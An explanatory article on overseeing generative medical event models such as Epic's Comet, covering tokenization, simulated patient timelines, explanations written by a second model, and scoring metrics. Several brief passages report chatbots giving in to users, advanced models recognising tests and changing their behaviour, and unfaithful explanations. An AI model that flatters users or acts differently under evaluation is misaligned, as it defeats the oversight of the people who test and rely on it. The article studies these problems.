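# Overseeing AI models that work on codes and event streams instead of language

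## How a model reads and writes medical events

An electronic health record (EHR) is a health service's digital record of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and visits. Much of it consists of clinical codes rather than prose. A clinical code is a standard symbol for a diagnosis, drug, test or procedure, such as E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications, and hospitals store each one with a date or time. Researchers have trained neural networks on sequences of these codes for about ten years, and the recent networks have designs adapted from the language models behind chatbots. Such a network, called an event model, takes in a patient's past as a sequence of coded, timed events and predicts which events come next, with codes rather than sentences as both input and output.

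Hospitals want such models to estimate which patients will have a stroke or return within a month. Overseeing a model means testing it before use, watching it during use and investigating it after a failure. This division follows *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 summary by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that deals mostly with systems working in language. For an event model, testing might mean comparing predicted risks with what happened to patients whose records were not used in training. Watching might mean repeating that comparison every month, and investigating might mean finding out why the model gave a low risk to a patient who died. All three depend on knowing exactly what enters and leaves the model, which is hard to guess from a patient's chart.

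### From chart to tokens

Event models and chatbots are both transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are items from a fixed list. A chatbot's tokens are mostly words and fragments of words. For health records, the designers have to create the list themselves. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the 7,105 tokens of Comet, a family of event models from Epic, the largest American vendor of health-record software.

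Comet's diagnoses use ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. Waxler and colleagues split each code into as many as three tokens. The first three characters give the disease category, the next two the details, and the last two any extension, so 2,429 tokens can represent a far larger number of diagnoses. Drug codes come from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which sorts drugs by the organ they act on and by their chemistry. Splitting these codes in the same way requires only 289 tokens. Only the 1,500 most common procedures have tokens, one for each procedure.

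Test results are numbers, and a finite list of tokens cannot include every number. Waxler and colleagues therefore sorted the results of each of the 1,000 most common laboratory tests into ten bins with equal numbers of results. Each result becomes two tokens, one for the test and one for the bin. All the tests share the same ten bin tokens, so "bin 9" can only be interpreted together with the test token before it.

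Binning discards information. *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of blood potassium readings of 5.5 and 7.0, which are both too high but carry different risks to the heart, and which ten bins would probably put together. Lee and colleagues trained 156 models on MIMIC-IV, a research data set of hospital, intensive-care and emergency records from one Boston hospital, and found no consistent gain from using 20, 30 or 100 bins. Their test concerned averages over many patients on the second day in hospital, so the lost detail could still matter for the rare patient with a potassium of 7.0.

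Merging a test and the bin for its result into a single token helped in six of the eight groups of outcomes examined. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, found the same on records from a Toronto children's hospital, where merged tokens did better on 73 of 74 prediction tasks. The average gain was small, at 0.008 in AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The paper's explanation is that a high bin after glucose points to diabetes while the same bin after creatinine points to failing kidneys, and with separate tokens the network has to learn each such pairing from limited data.

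A model can receive timing through special time tokens or through the position number that a transformer attaches to every token. Comet has 13 time tokens, beginning with "1–5 minutes", and represents a gap of several years as a row of six-month tokens. Position numbers normally count 1, 2, 3, but Guo and colleagues replaced them with the patient's age in days, so two tests on one day share a position and a test a year later is 365 positions later. This did better than time tokens on 71 of the 74 tasks, again by a small margin. In a separate comparison, even plain order with no timing did slightly better than time tokens.

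That result covers models that only read a history. A model that writes a future must also output the gaps between events, which it can do with time tokens and no extra components. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, used in Delphi-2M, a small model of more than 1,000 diseases. Delphi-2M takes age as a continuous quantity and outputs a daily rate for every disease and for death. A program uses these rates to draw both the next event and the wait until it happens. The training data came from UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million British volunteers.

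The table below shows an invented patient in simplified Comet tokens. A real sequence would also include the patient's race and the period when the record starts.

| No. | Token | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | The patient's sex |
| 2 | Age 55–59 | Age at the first visit on record, in a five-year band |
| 3 | Beginning of sequence | The history starts here |
| 4 | Office visit: start | She arrives at a clinic |
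| 5 | Family medicine | The department |
| 6 | Fatigue | Her reason for coming |
| 7 | E11 | Diagnosis, first part: type 2 diabetes |
| 8 | 9 | Diagnosis, second part: without complications |
| 9 | Haemoglobin A1c | A blood test of average sugar over recent months |
| 10 | Bin 9 | A result above about 80% of all results of this test |
| 11 | 1–5 minutes | Time passes |
| 12 | A10 | Drug order, first part: a drug for diabetes |
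| 13 | BA | Drug order, second part: the biguanide group |
| 14 | 02 | Drug order, third part: metformin |
| 15 | Office visit: end | She leaves |
| 16 | 3–6 months | Time passes |
| 17 | Office visit: start | She comes back |
| 18 | Family medicine | The department |
| 19 | Haemoglobin A1c | The same blood test |
| 20 | Bin 6 | A result a little above the middle |

The order of the tokens differs slightly from the order of events. The diabetes code comes before the blood test that a doctor would have based it on, because diagnoses in Epic's data have a date but no time, and Waxler and colleagues put them at the start of the visit. A test result appears at the time of the blood draw, even if the laboratory reported it much later. The drug tokens record an order for metformin, but not the dose or whether she took it. Comet also leaves out doctors' notes, images, allergies and vital signs such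 as blood pressure.

### Training on the next event

Experts don't need to label the training data, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the record. Given the first nine tokens of the table, the network turns each one into a list of numbers. Its successive layers then update each list with information from the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. From the ninth token's updated list, the network computes the probability that each of the 7,105 possible tokens comes tenth.

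The true tenth token is "bin 9". The penalty for this step is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. If the network gives every token in the list the same probability, the penalty is about 8.9. A network that has learned the link between diabetes and high blood sugar might give "bin 9" a probability of 0.2, which reduces the penalty to 1.6. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty slightly. It does the same at the other positions and for the other patients.

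Because the model is trained to predict every token, long records have more influence on its training. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical patient in MIMIC-IV has a history of hundreds of tokens, but most of the training data comes from histories of many thousands, which belong to patients with long or severe illness. The usual procedure also joins all patients' records into one stream and cuts it into equal windows, so the model may predict one patient's next event partly from another patient's records. Placidi and colleagues blocked attention between patients and gave short histories more weight. On four MIMIC-IV tasks, this raised F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 9.3% relative to the usual procedure. Performance also improved on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records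 from many American hospitals.

Comet's training packed patients together too, with a separating token between them. Waxler and colleagues judged from their own experiments that this was enough.

### Two ways to get a prediction

The first way to predict an outcome is to use the model as a summariser. An analyst freezes the trained network, feeds in a patient's history and takes the list of numbers the network produces at the last event (768 numbers in Guo and colleagues' experiments). A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, then learns to turn these numbers into the risk of one outcome. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) calls this linear probing, its usual name. Training the classifier requires past patients with known outcomes, and each new question requires its own classifier. Once trained, the classifier gives an answer quickly and always gives the same risk for the same history.

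The second way is to have the model write a simulated timeline, which is one possible future for this patient. After token 20, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again to get new probabilities. It continues until the timeline covers, say, two more years. The program repeats this many times from the same history, and the estimated risk of an event is the share of timelines that contain it. People can use one batch of timelines to answer many questions, including some that nobody had thought of when the model was trained.

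Counting has complications of its own. Comet's time tokens cover ranges, so the program moves its clock forward by the geometric midpoint of each range, which for "3–6 months" is about 4.2 months. Some timelines also use up their allowance of tokens before the two years are over. Waxler and colleagues count them if the event has already occurred and otherwise drop them:

risk = timelines with the event ÷ (timelines with the event + timelines that reach the end without it)

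Suppose that 60 timelines for the invented patient include 9 with an emergency visit, 48 that run the full two years without one, and 3 that stop early. Excluding the 3 that stop early, her risk is 9 ÷ 57, or about 16%. Those 3 are unlikely to be a random sample, since timelines with more medical care run out of tokens sooner. For rare diseases, Waxler and colleagues allow up to two more attempts to generate a complete timeline, and they list the problem as unfinished work.

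The estimates also vary by chance. With 60 timelines, a risk of 16% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so a second run could easily give 12% or 20%. Small risks are harder to estimate, because the lowest figure above zero that 60 timelines can produce is 1.7%, and a patient whose true risk is 1% will get an estimate of zero more than half the time. This matters for Comet because Waxler and colleagues used 60 timelines to predict first diagnoses of diseases that fewer than 1.5% of the patients went on to develop. Accuracy on these diseases was especially sensitive to the number of timelines. Across the tasks they checked, improvement began to level off at around 64 timelines.

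The two ways can give different estimates of how good a model is. *PedsFM* (2026) studied a model trained on children's hospital records. Classifiers on the frozen network did about as well as a standard machine-learning method at predicting early death and the start of drugs that raise blood pressure. On four tasks about abnormal laboratory values, they did worse than scores computed from the model's own predictions, even when trained on all the available examples. It also mattered which numbers were extracted from the network, since a summary of the whole sequence held useful information that the last position alone did not. A hospital that tests a classifier built on an event model therefore learns rather little about the timelines the same model would write.

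Developers can also train the whole network further for a particular task. In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with ReClaim, a model of American insurance claims, and its average score for predicting new diseases rose by 13.8 percentage points. This training changes the network, so any earlier tests examined a different version of it.

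### From Comet to Curiosity

Comet's data come from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records contributed by health systems that use Epic's software. Waxler and colleagues kept the records of adults who had at least two face-to-face visits within two years. This left 118 million patients and 115 billion events (151 billion tokens) between January 2012 and April 2025. They set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing, so the test patients come from the same hospitals and years as the rest.

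The three Comet models have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. They are small compared with today's chatbots, but were trained heavily for their size. The largest processed 1.7 trillion tokens in training, about twelve passes over the records. It can take in 8,192 tokens at once. Many patients have longer histories, so the program cuts off the oldest part, including the tokens for age and sex at the front. On most of 78 prediction tasks, the largest model matched or beat models built for that task alone. ReClaim has more parameters, 1.7 billion, but was trained on fewer events, 43.8 billion.

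Epic has since renamed the models Curiosity. According to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026), Epic opened them to the Cosmos research community in February 2026, along with tools for viewing a patient's projected timelines. In an early use, *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* applied Curiosity to the old records of 3,000 people whom emergency departments had sent home, and no doctor acted on the predictions. In August 2026, Epic told its annual users' meeting that twenty healthcare organisations were working to validate Curiosity and that it planned to build the model into its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

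Epic plans to give clinicians summaries of the simulated timelines within their normal software, and promises that each use will be evaluated individually before it becomes routine. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only people approved by a participating organisation can have direct access to Cosmos, and nobody can buy access. An independent evaluator who wants to test Curiosity on Cosmos data therefore has to go through one of Epic's customers.

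### Other streams of events

Little in this method is specific to medicine. ReClaim already mixes payments with diagnoses. In a claim for a scan, for example, a token for the procedure sits next to a token for its cost. A model of bank payments can use the type of shop, a band for the amount and the time since the last purchase. Machine logs suit the approach even better, because software writes most log lines from a limited set of templates and stamps each with a time. Protein models use an alphabet of about twenty amino acids, with order along the chain in place of time. A heart trace is a continuous signal, so developers commonly cut it into short stretches and let the network turn each stretch into numbers or into an entry in a learned list. These learned entries have no code book, so a doctor can't look up what one means as they could with a diagnosis code such as E11.

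## What is lost when a model cannot be read or questioned

People who oversee a chatbot do much of the work in ordinary language. They give it instructions, ask it for reasons, read the reasoning it writes before answering, and read its answers to judge them. They also have a second model grade the answers and train the chatbot to refuse certain requests. UK AISI sorts what an overseer can examine into four "surfaces": a model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the text it writes while working on a task), its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. Comet has internal activations, and an overseer can treat its predictions as actions, but it has no chain of thought and sends no messages.

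### What an event model offers in place of language

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary event models as "not promptable" because the patient's history is their only input. To estimate the risk of readmission, a user has to simulate timelines and count those that include a readmission. The paper's model, also called EveryQuery, takes a question along with the history. Each question is written in a small coded language and names an event and a window of time. Death in hospital becomes (death, (0, discharge)), meaning a death code between now and discharge. Readmission becomes (admission, (discharge, 30d)), given that the patient survives to discharge. The model returns a probability directly, with about 580 times less computing than simulation. On MIMIC-IV its AUROC was on average 14.3% higher than that of an event model that drew 20 timelines per patient,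 though on a smaller data set the two did about equally well. Users can ask about future events in the coded language, but they can't use it to give instructions such as "ignore the patient's race" or "be careful when the record is short".

A language model can also translate ordinary words for a model that cannot read them. In *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a clinician describes a scenario, a language model turns the description into coded constraints, and the clinician confirms them before a separate program generates numerical intensive-care records. The confirmation lets the clinician catch the language model's mistakes. It might, for instance, write a creatinine of 150 mg/dL when the highest value the program allows is 20.

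Asking for reasons is harder to replace, because an event model cannot be asked why it made a prediction. An analyst can instead edit the record and run the simulation again. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) did this for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Raising C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, led to more simulated deaths, and worse kidney function led to fewer simulated prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir. Both results fit medical knowledge, although the second concerns how doctors prescribe. Such an experiment shows how the output responds to one change in the input, but the analyst still has to guess which change to try, whereas a chatbot asked for reasons will at least propose some. Waxler and colleagues leave what-if analyses of Comet to future work.

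For written reasoning an event model has no substitute at all. Between the history and the next token there are only lists of numbers.

Once software has replaced the codes with names, experts can judge an event model's output by reading it, but they often disagree. Yang and colleagues asked four clinicians to rate generated courses of patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Clinical plausibility averaged 4.10 out of 5. Two clinicians gave the same score only 51.7% of the time, though they were usually within a point of each other. A good rating also means only that such a course could happen, not that it will happen as often as the model predicts. Counting how often events occur is a better way to check that. Waxler and colleagues generated 25 one-year timelines for each of 20,000 patients and found few malformed codes. Diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures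 also came up about as often as in the same patients' real following year.

A second model can grade clinical text fairly well. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked language models on tasks such as finding the final diagnosis in another model's answer, and their precision (the share of positive findings that were correct) was at least 0.95. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that these judges can share failure modes with the models they grade. For generated records, Yang and colleagues used a different kind of judge, a small neural network trained to tell generated sequences from real ones. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 87%, depending on the generator, where guessing would score 50%. This judge measures only realism, and nobody can ask it to look for unsafe drug combinations, as they could ask a language model.

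The ability to refuse is the smallest loss, because a chatbot's refusals mostly prevent it from helping with harmful requests, and Comet cannot receive requests. Comet's vocabulary has no token for declining, and it outputs probabilities even for a record unlike anything in its training data. A hospital would want the system to decline when a patient is too unusual for a prediction, and software around the model has to do this. Yang and colleagues' program has a simple version, which rejects malformed requests and flags values outside fixed ranges.

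### Three senses of "readable"

"Readable" has at least three meanings, and these losses do not all come from codes that nobody can read. A symbol is readable if someone can look it up, an output if an expert can examine it and judge its quality, and a process if the system states how it arrived at the output. The table applies these meanings to four kinds of data that a model might generate.

| Data | Can someone look up a symbol? | Can an expert judge an output by eye? | Does the model state its process? |
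|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis sequence | Yes. E11 is type 2 diabetes | Partly. Clinicians can spot an impossible course but disagree about plausible ones | No |
| Protein sequence | Yes. M is the amino acid methionine | Hardly. A biologist usually needs software or a laboratory to learn whether the chain folds and works | No |
| Payment stream | Yes. 5411 is the category code for grocery shops | Partly. A fraud analyst can spot odd spending, but habits vary a great deal | No |
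| Heart trace | No. One voltage reading, or one entry in a learned list, means nothing alone | Yes. A cardiologist can read the trace once software has drawn it | No |

The protein and the heart trace have opposite answers in the first two columns, which shows that experts can sometimes judge an output without a code book and sometimes can't judge it even with one. A chatbot's answer to a medical question does well in both columns and also comes with an account of how it was produced, though that account is somewhat doubtful.

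Even when a reader can look up a code, its definition may not explain how a model uses it. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built from the records of the University of Tokyo Hospital. The simulator works with any coding system because it learns how to use each code from the records and never uses the code's name. If someone had replaced every code with an arbitrary number before training, it would have learned the same patterns. Its predictions depend on when and for whom the hospital's staff entered each code, which may not match the definition that a committee agreed on for the code book.

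### How much of the argument survives

The pessimistic argument about event models is that the tools for overseeing language models fail on them, because those tools depend on text about the model's process and event models produce no such text.

The second premise is true of Comet and its relatives, but the first is true of only two of the tools, asking for reasons and reading the reasoning, and those two do fail. Judging an answer requires an output on a subject the judge knows about, such as a simulated timeline. Grading by a second model has the same requirement, although the grader has to be a different kind of model. Giving instructions requires an input channel, and Chandak and colleagues have built one for questions about the future. An overseer of an event model can therefore still find out what it predicts and how good the predictions are, but has lost the usual ways of asking why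 the model made them.

That may still overstate the loss, because a language model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what the model computes. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found, on 150 medical exam questions, that the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those given for wrong ones. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls reading such reasoning imperfect but promising. An investigator can also test a stated reason against the model's behaviour, whereas an investigator of Comet has no stated reason to start from.

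There is a better case for saying that event models need less questioning in the first place. Chatbots tend to give in to their users. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations, and each judged that the chatbot had given in about 45% of the time. UK AISI reports that the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Nobody has reported either problem in an event model. An event model's input contains no user to please, and its training rewards only accurate prediction of the next token, so it is hard to see how flattery would arise. Its outputs are also too narrow to persuade anyone, since they are only lists of codes.

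This removes some reasons to question a model, but not the most common one, which is that a risk estimate may be wrong and somebody has to find out how. People's opinions can also still affect an event model, because a doctor who suspects a disease orders tests for it, and the orders enter the record. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that Comet's early warnings of some diseases may reflect investigations that doctors had already begun.

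### Reading a simulated timeline

Comet's developers, Waxler and colleagues, claim "a unique form of interpretability" for their model because clinicians can study the events that lead up to an outcome in individual timelines. Akagi and colleagues argue the same for the Tokyo simulator, suggesting that a clinician can follow the simulated course of a patient who dies and assess the likely causes.

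Nine of the 57 usable timelines for the invented patient with diabetes included an emergency visit. Suppose that in six of the nine, a kidney infection came shortly before the visit. Her doctor would then know more than the 16% figure alone, and could ask her about symptoms. Later tokens in the simulation also depend on the infection, so it can raise the probability of an emergency visit. An analyst could check whether it does by deleting the infection and rerunning the timeline from that point many times.

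But nothing in the timelines explains why the infection turned up six times rather than once. The model computed its probability from her history, and no token records whether the diabetes code mattered, or the high blood sugar, or just her visits to clinics where people test for infections. A timeline gives no reason for the first simulated event, but it gives part of the reason for later ones, in the sense that the model's output depends on the events before them. The standard reply to the developers, that a timeline shows what the model predicts and not why, is therefore slightly too strong for those later events. A model of the order of events in records cannot establish whether infections of this kind cause emergency visits in real patients.

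There are also far too many timelines to read. Akagi and colleagues ran 256 simulations from each of 103,579 points in patients' hospital stays, which made about 26.5 million timelines. A clinician could look at only a handful, and would tend to pick the dramatic ones. A death in 3 of 256 simulations means a risk of about 1%, but a detailed day-by-day account of it can easily feel like a forecast. Summaries like those Epic plans would help, but they would turn the timelines back into counts. Akagi and colleagues also offer a display of the model's attention weights for each simulated entry, but this is a form of attribution, which divides the prediction among its inputs and has little to do with reading the timeline.

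### Having a second model explain the first

Printing names in place of codes makes a timeline readable but doesn't change the model. A more ambitious fix is to have a language model write an explanation of each prediction. The tests described here used simpler risk models than Comet, but a language model explaining an event model's prediction would also be describing a calculation it didn't perform.

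Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, gave a small language model the first day's data on intensive-care patients and had it explain the risk of death that another model had predicted. The explanations scored 0.67 out of 1 for plausibility, but the factors they named had an overlap of only 0.17 with the three that had most influenced the risk model. In half the cases there was no overlap. Zhu and colleagues then split the work into four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines. The score for use of guidelines rose from 0.14 to 0.76, while the overlap fell to 0.08. With only 14 cases the fall could be chance, but the explanations made better use of guidelines without matching the risk model any more closely.

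In that experiment the language model had to guess what the risk model relied on. Supplying the attribution scores helps a great deal. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the three most influential factors behind decisions about loans, jobs and education, and marked whether each factor had counted for or against the person. The weakest language model described the direction correctly for 71% of factors, and the strongest for 99%. Most errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. For example, in a model that predicted which employees would leave, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles,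 Fragile Narratives*, describe a credit decision in which an even smaller language model reversed the direction of three of the four factors it was given. Stronger models make few of these mistakes, so this part of the problem may well be temporary.

Even a language model that explained attribution scores perfectly would pass on any faults in them. Pratama and Tseng call a set of attribution scores "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) reports such a fault in models that predict who will develop Alzheimer's disease. When a patient had not had a brain scan or a spinal-fluid test, the program filled in a substitute value, and the attribution method then gave these missing tests between 12% and 23% of the total credit. Some of the written explanations cited the missing tests as evidence.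 Telling the language model which tests were missing reduced such citations by a factor of twenty.

Kamalov also used software to check statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction. The software put the real result back and ran the prediction again. Without this check, 27% to 41% of the statements were correct. With it, 69% were correct for freely downloadable language models and 99.9% for a commercial one. The check did not improve the accuracy of statements about the direction of a factor.

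Other results are more encouraging. In *NEURON* (2026), written explanations covered 94% of the total attributed weight, and on criteria meant to reflect human understanding they scored 0.81, against 0.56 for the raw scores. In *DISSOLVR* (2026), which concerns a model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, a language model explained predictions from the trained model and from an untrained copy with random parameters. The two sets of explanations had little in common, so the language model was evidently using the evidence it received and not just repeating general chemistry knowledge. The same comparison would be easy to run on an event model, but it can only show that the explanations respond to the evidence, not that they describe it accurately.

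*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the model's actual process. A second model that explains an event model's predictions is good at plausibility because its training text contains a respectable medical reason for almost any risk. But it never receives the event model's computation, so its explanations may not be faithful. Suppose the invented patient's risk is high mainly because people with many past visits tend to have more visits. A language model given her record will probably write about diabetes. Her doctor will agree, and nobody will learn that the prediction rests on a count of appointments. When the event model relies on the things a doctor would rely on, the explanation will usually be right. It is most likely to be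 wrong when the event model relies on something odd, and those are the cases an overseer needs to find.

### Using a language model instead

The most drastic fix is to replace the event model with a language model that works from the record written out as text. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with two others on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of patient records from a single institution.

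The simplest method sorts diagnoses and drugs into 388 broad categories and counts how often each occurred in the past year and, separately, before that. A standard machine-learning program predicts the outcome from these 776 counts. Another method uses CLMBR, an earlier model that Waxler and colleagues describe as a next-code predictor. CLMBR summarises the history as a list of numbers for a classifier. The text pipeline turns the record into a list of entries such as "Cholangitis at 66". A language model condenses the list into a summary with a risk rating and a short justification, and a text classifier turns the summary into a probability. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method for predictions at the earliest eligible visit.

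| Outcome | Counts | CLMBR | Text pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of a week or more | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| High blood pressure | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| High blood lipids | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
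| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

Counting came first on five of the eight outcomes, one of them narrowly, and the text pipeline came first on the other three. CLMBR came first on none and trailed the text pipeline on seven. When Gao and colleagues predicted from each patient's latest visit instead, CLMBR came first on one outcome, long stays. The text pipeline's large lead on lupus is less certain than it looks, because on a second measure, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare, the pipeline came last of the three at the earliest visit, though first at the latest.

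Small gaps in the table mean little because each figure is the best of several versions. The language models were small ones from 2024, and current ones might do better. The comparison is weak evidence about Comet, because it did not involve simulated timelines and Comet was trained on far more data than CLMBR. But it does undermine the assumption that a hospital must accept an unreadable model to get accurate predictions of a single outcome.

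The text pipeline has an advantage over an explanation written afterwards, because its classifier receives only the summary. An analyst can change a sentence in the summary and see whether the predicted risk changes. In one case the language model rated a 66-year-old's risk of pancreatic cancer as moderate, citing a blocked bile duct and an infection of the bile ducts, and the patient later received that diagnosis. The doubts about written reasoning still apply to why the model picked those findings out of a long record. The counting method produces no prose, but each of its 776 inputs has a name and an obvious meaning. As tested, neither method can simulate a patient's future, so a hospital that chose one of them over Comet would lose the ability to ask unplanned questions.

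## Scoring predictions against what happened

Testing before use is the part of oversight that carries over best from language models to event models, and in one respect it is easier for event models. Someone has to read a chatbot's medical advice to judge it, and readers disagree, but a program can check a forecast of a hospital admission against the patient's later records. If the records are old, an analyst can do this without waiting, by cutting each test patient's history at a chosen date, giving the model the part before the cut and scoring its predictions against the part after. The codes in the second part can be wrong or missing, so the test compares predictions with what staff recorded, which may differ from what happened. Choosing a score is also difficult, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

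### What each score measures

Held-out loss is the training penalty, −ln(p), averaged over the records of patients the model did not see in training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It scores every token, so nobody has to choose an outcome to predict. *Scaling laws for autoregressive foundation models on observational health event streams* (Fridgeirsson and Rijnbeek) reports this loss for models of 2.9 million Dutch patients. It was 2.19 for clinical codes, 2.40 for time gaps and 3.87 for numeric values such as test results. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 11% for the true code and about 2% for the true numeric value.

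Loss is useful for comparing versions of one model. Waxler and colleagues found that Comet's scores on clinical tasks rose steadily as its training loss fell. But loss isn't a fair way to compare models with different token lists, because picking the right bin out of ten is easier than out of a hundred. It is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts any particular outcome. Routine visits and tests make up most of a record, so a model could have a low loss and still predict strokes badly.

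The other common scores concern one outcome at a time. They can diverge widely, as they do for a risk model that Epic supplies with its record software. This is a conventional model rather than an event model, and it estimates a patient's risk of opioid overdose or opioid use disorder. In a 2026 validation, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues followed about 705,000 primary care patients in three American health systems for a year after the software scored them.

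| | Diagnosis or overdose within a year | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,926 | 702,103 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,406 | 704,768 |

The AUROC was 0.815, which Hooker and colleagues call excellent. Sensitivity, the share of events that the model identified, was 7.8% (185 of 2,362). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who went on to have the event, was 6.9% (185 of 2,665).

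These figures are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Most of the 2,362 patients who had the event ranked above most of the others, but below the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms, because there were almost 300 patients without the event for each patient with it. Flagging 5% of the unaffected patients would produce about 35,000 false alarms.

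Sensitivity and positive predictive value also have a limitation, since both describe a single threshold and can be low even when the ranking is useful. The flagged patients had the event about twenty times as often as the average patient. A positive predictive value of 6.9% may be enough if the response is harmless and takes little effort, such as a question at the next appointment. Plain accuracy is a worse measure than any of these. The score classified 99.3% of patients correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would have been right about 99.7%.

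Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a model gives a 16% risk, about 16 in 100 should have the event. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration, because halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Hooker and colleagues found that the opioid score was poorly calibrated and underestimated the risk for patients who went on to have the event. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a model that gave all 705,000 patients a risk of 0.3% would be almost perfectly calibrated overall but no help in choosing whom to treat.

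The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and it reflects both ranking and calibration. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a case where it conflicts with AUROC. Their event model, trained on MIMIC-IV, can predict risk directly, without simulation. For predictions of death in intensive care made at admission, its AUROC was 0.797, but its Brier score was slightly worse than if it had given every patient the average risk. Adding the first 24 hours of intensive care to the history raised the AUROC to 0.874 and made the Brier score better than that baseline.

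Poor calibration, unlike poor ranking, can often be fixed by adjusting a model's outputs without changing the model itself. Li and colleagues fitted such a correction on a separate group of patients. They then measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are as spread out as they should be and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Across 24 combinations of outcome and time span, the median slope after correction was 0.988, but 7 of the 24 slopes were still outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1.

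### Comet's 78 tasks

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks covering the contents of single visits, disease risk, the choice among similar diagnoses, and hospital use. Comet received no training for any of them. It simulated 20 to 80 timelines per patient, depending on the task.

For each task, Waxler and colleagues trained separate models to compare with Comet, using up to 5 million patient histories with known outcomes. One was a linear or logistic regression, and another was XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees. Both received only counts of each token in the history, without order or timing. For some tasks, they also trained a transformer with the same design as the middle-sized Comet. XGBoost was generally the strongest, and the published comparison uses the best of the three.

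Comet matches or beats the specialised models on most tasks, but its performance varies a good deal from task to task. The table shows how many of the 43 disease-risk tasks fall in each AUROC range for the largest Comet model.

| Group of tasks | Comet higher | Equal | Comet lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after a change of diabetes drugs | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Outcomes after a change of blood pressure drugs | 4 | 2 | 4 |
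| Outcomes after a change of lipid drugs | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Acute attacks of a known chronic disease | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First diagnosis of a disease | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 2 | 22 |

On these tasks, Comet did about as well as models built for the purpose, even though nobody had trained it on the questions. It beat them most clearly on two other tasks. Its AUROC for predicting readmission within 30 days was 0.770, compared with their 0.718, and its forecasts of the length of a hospital stay were off by an average of 2.9 days, compared with 3.3 for theirs.

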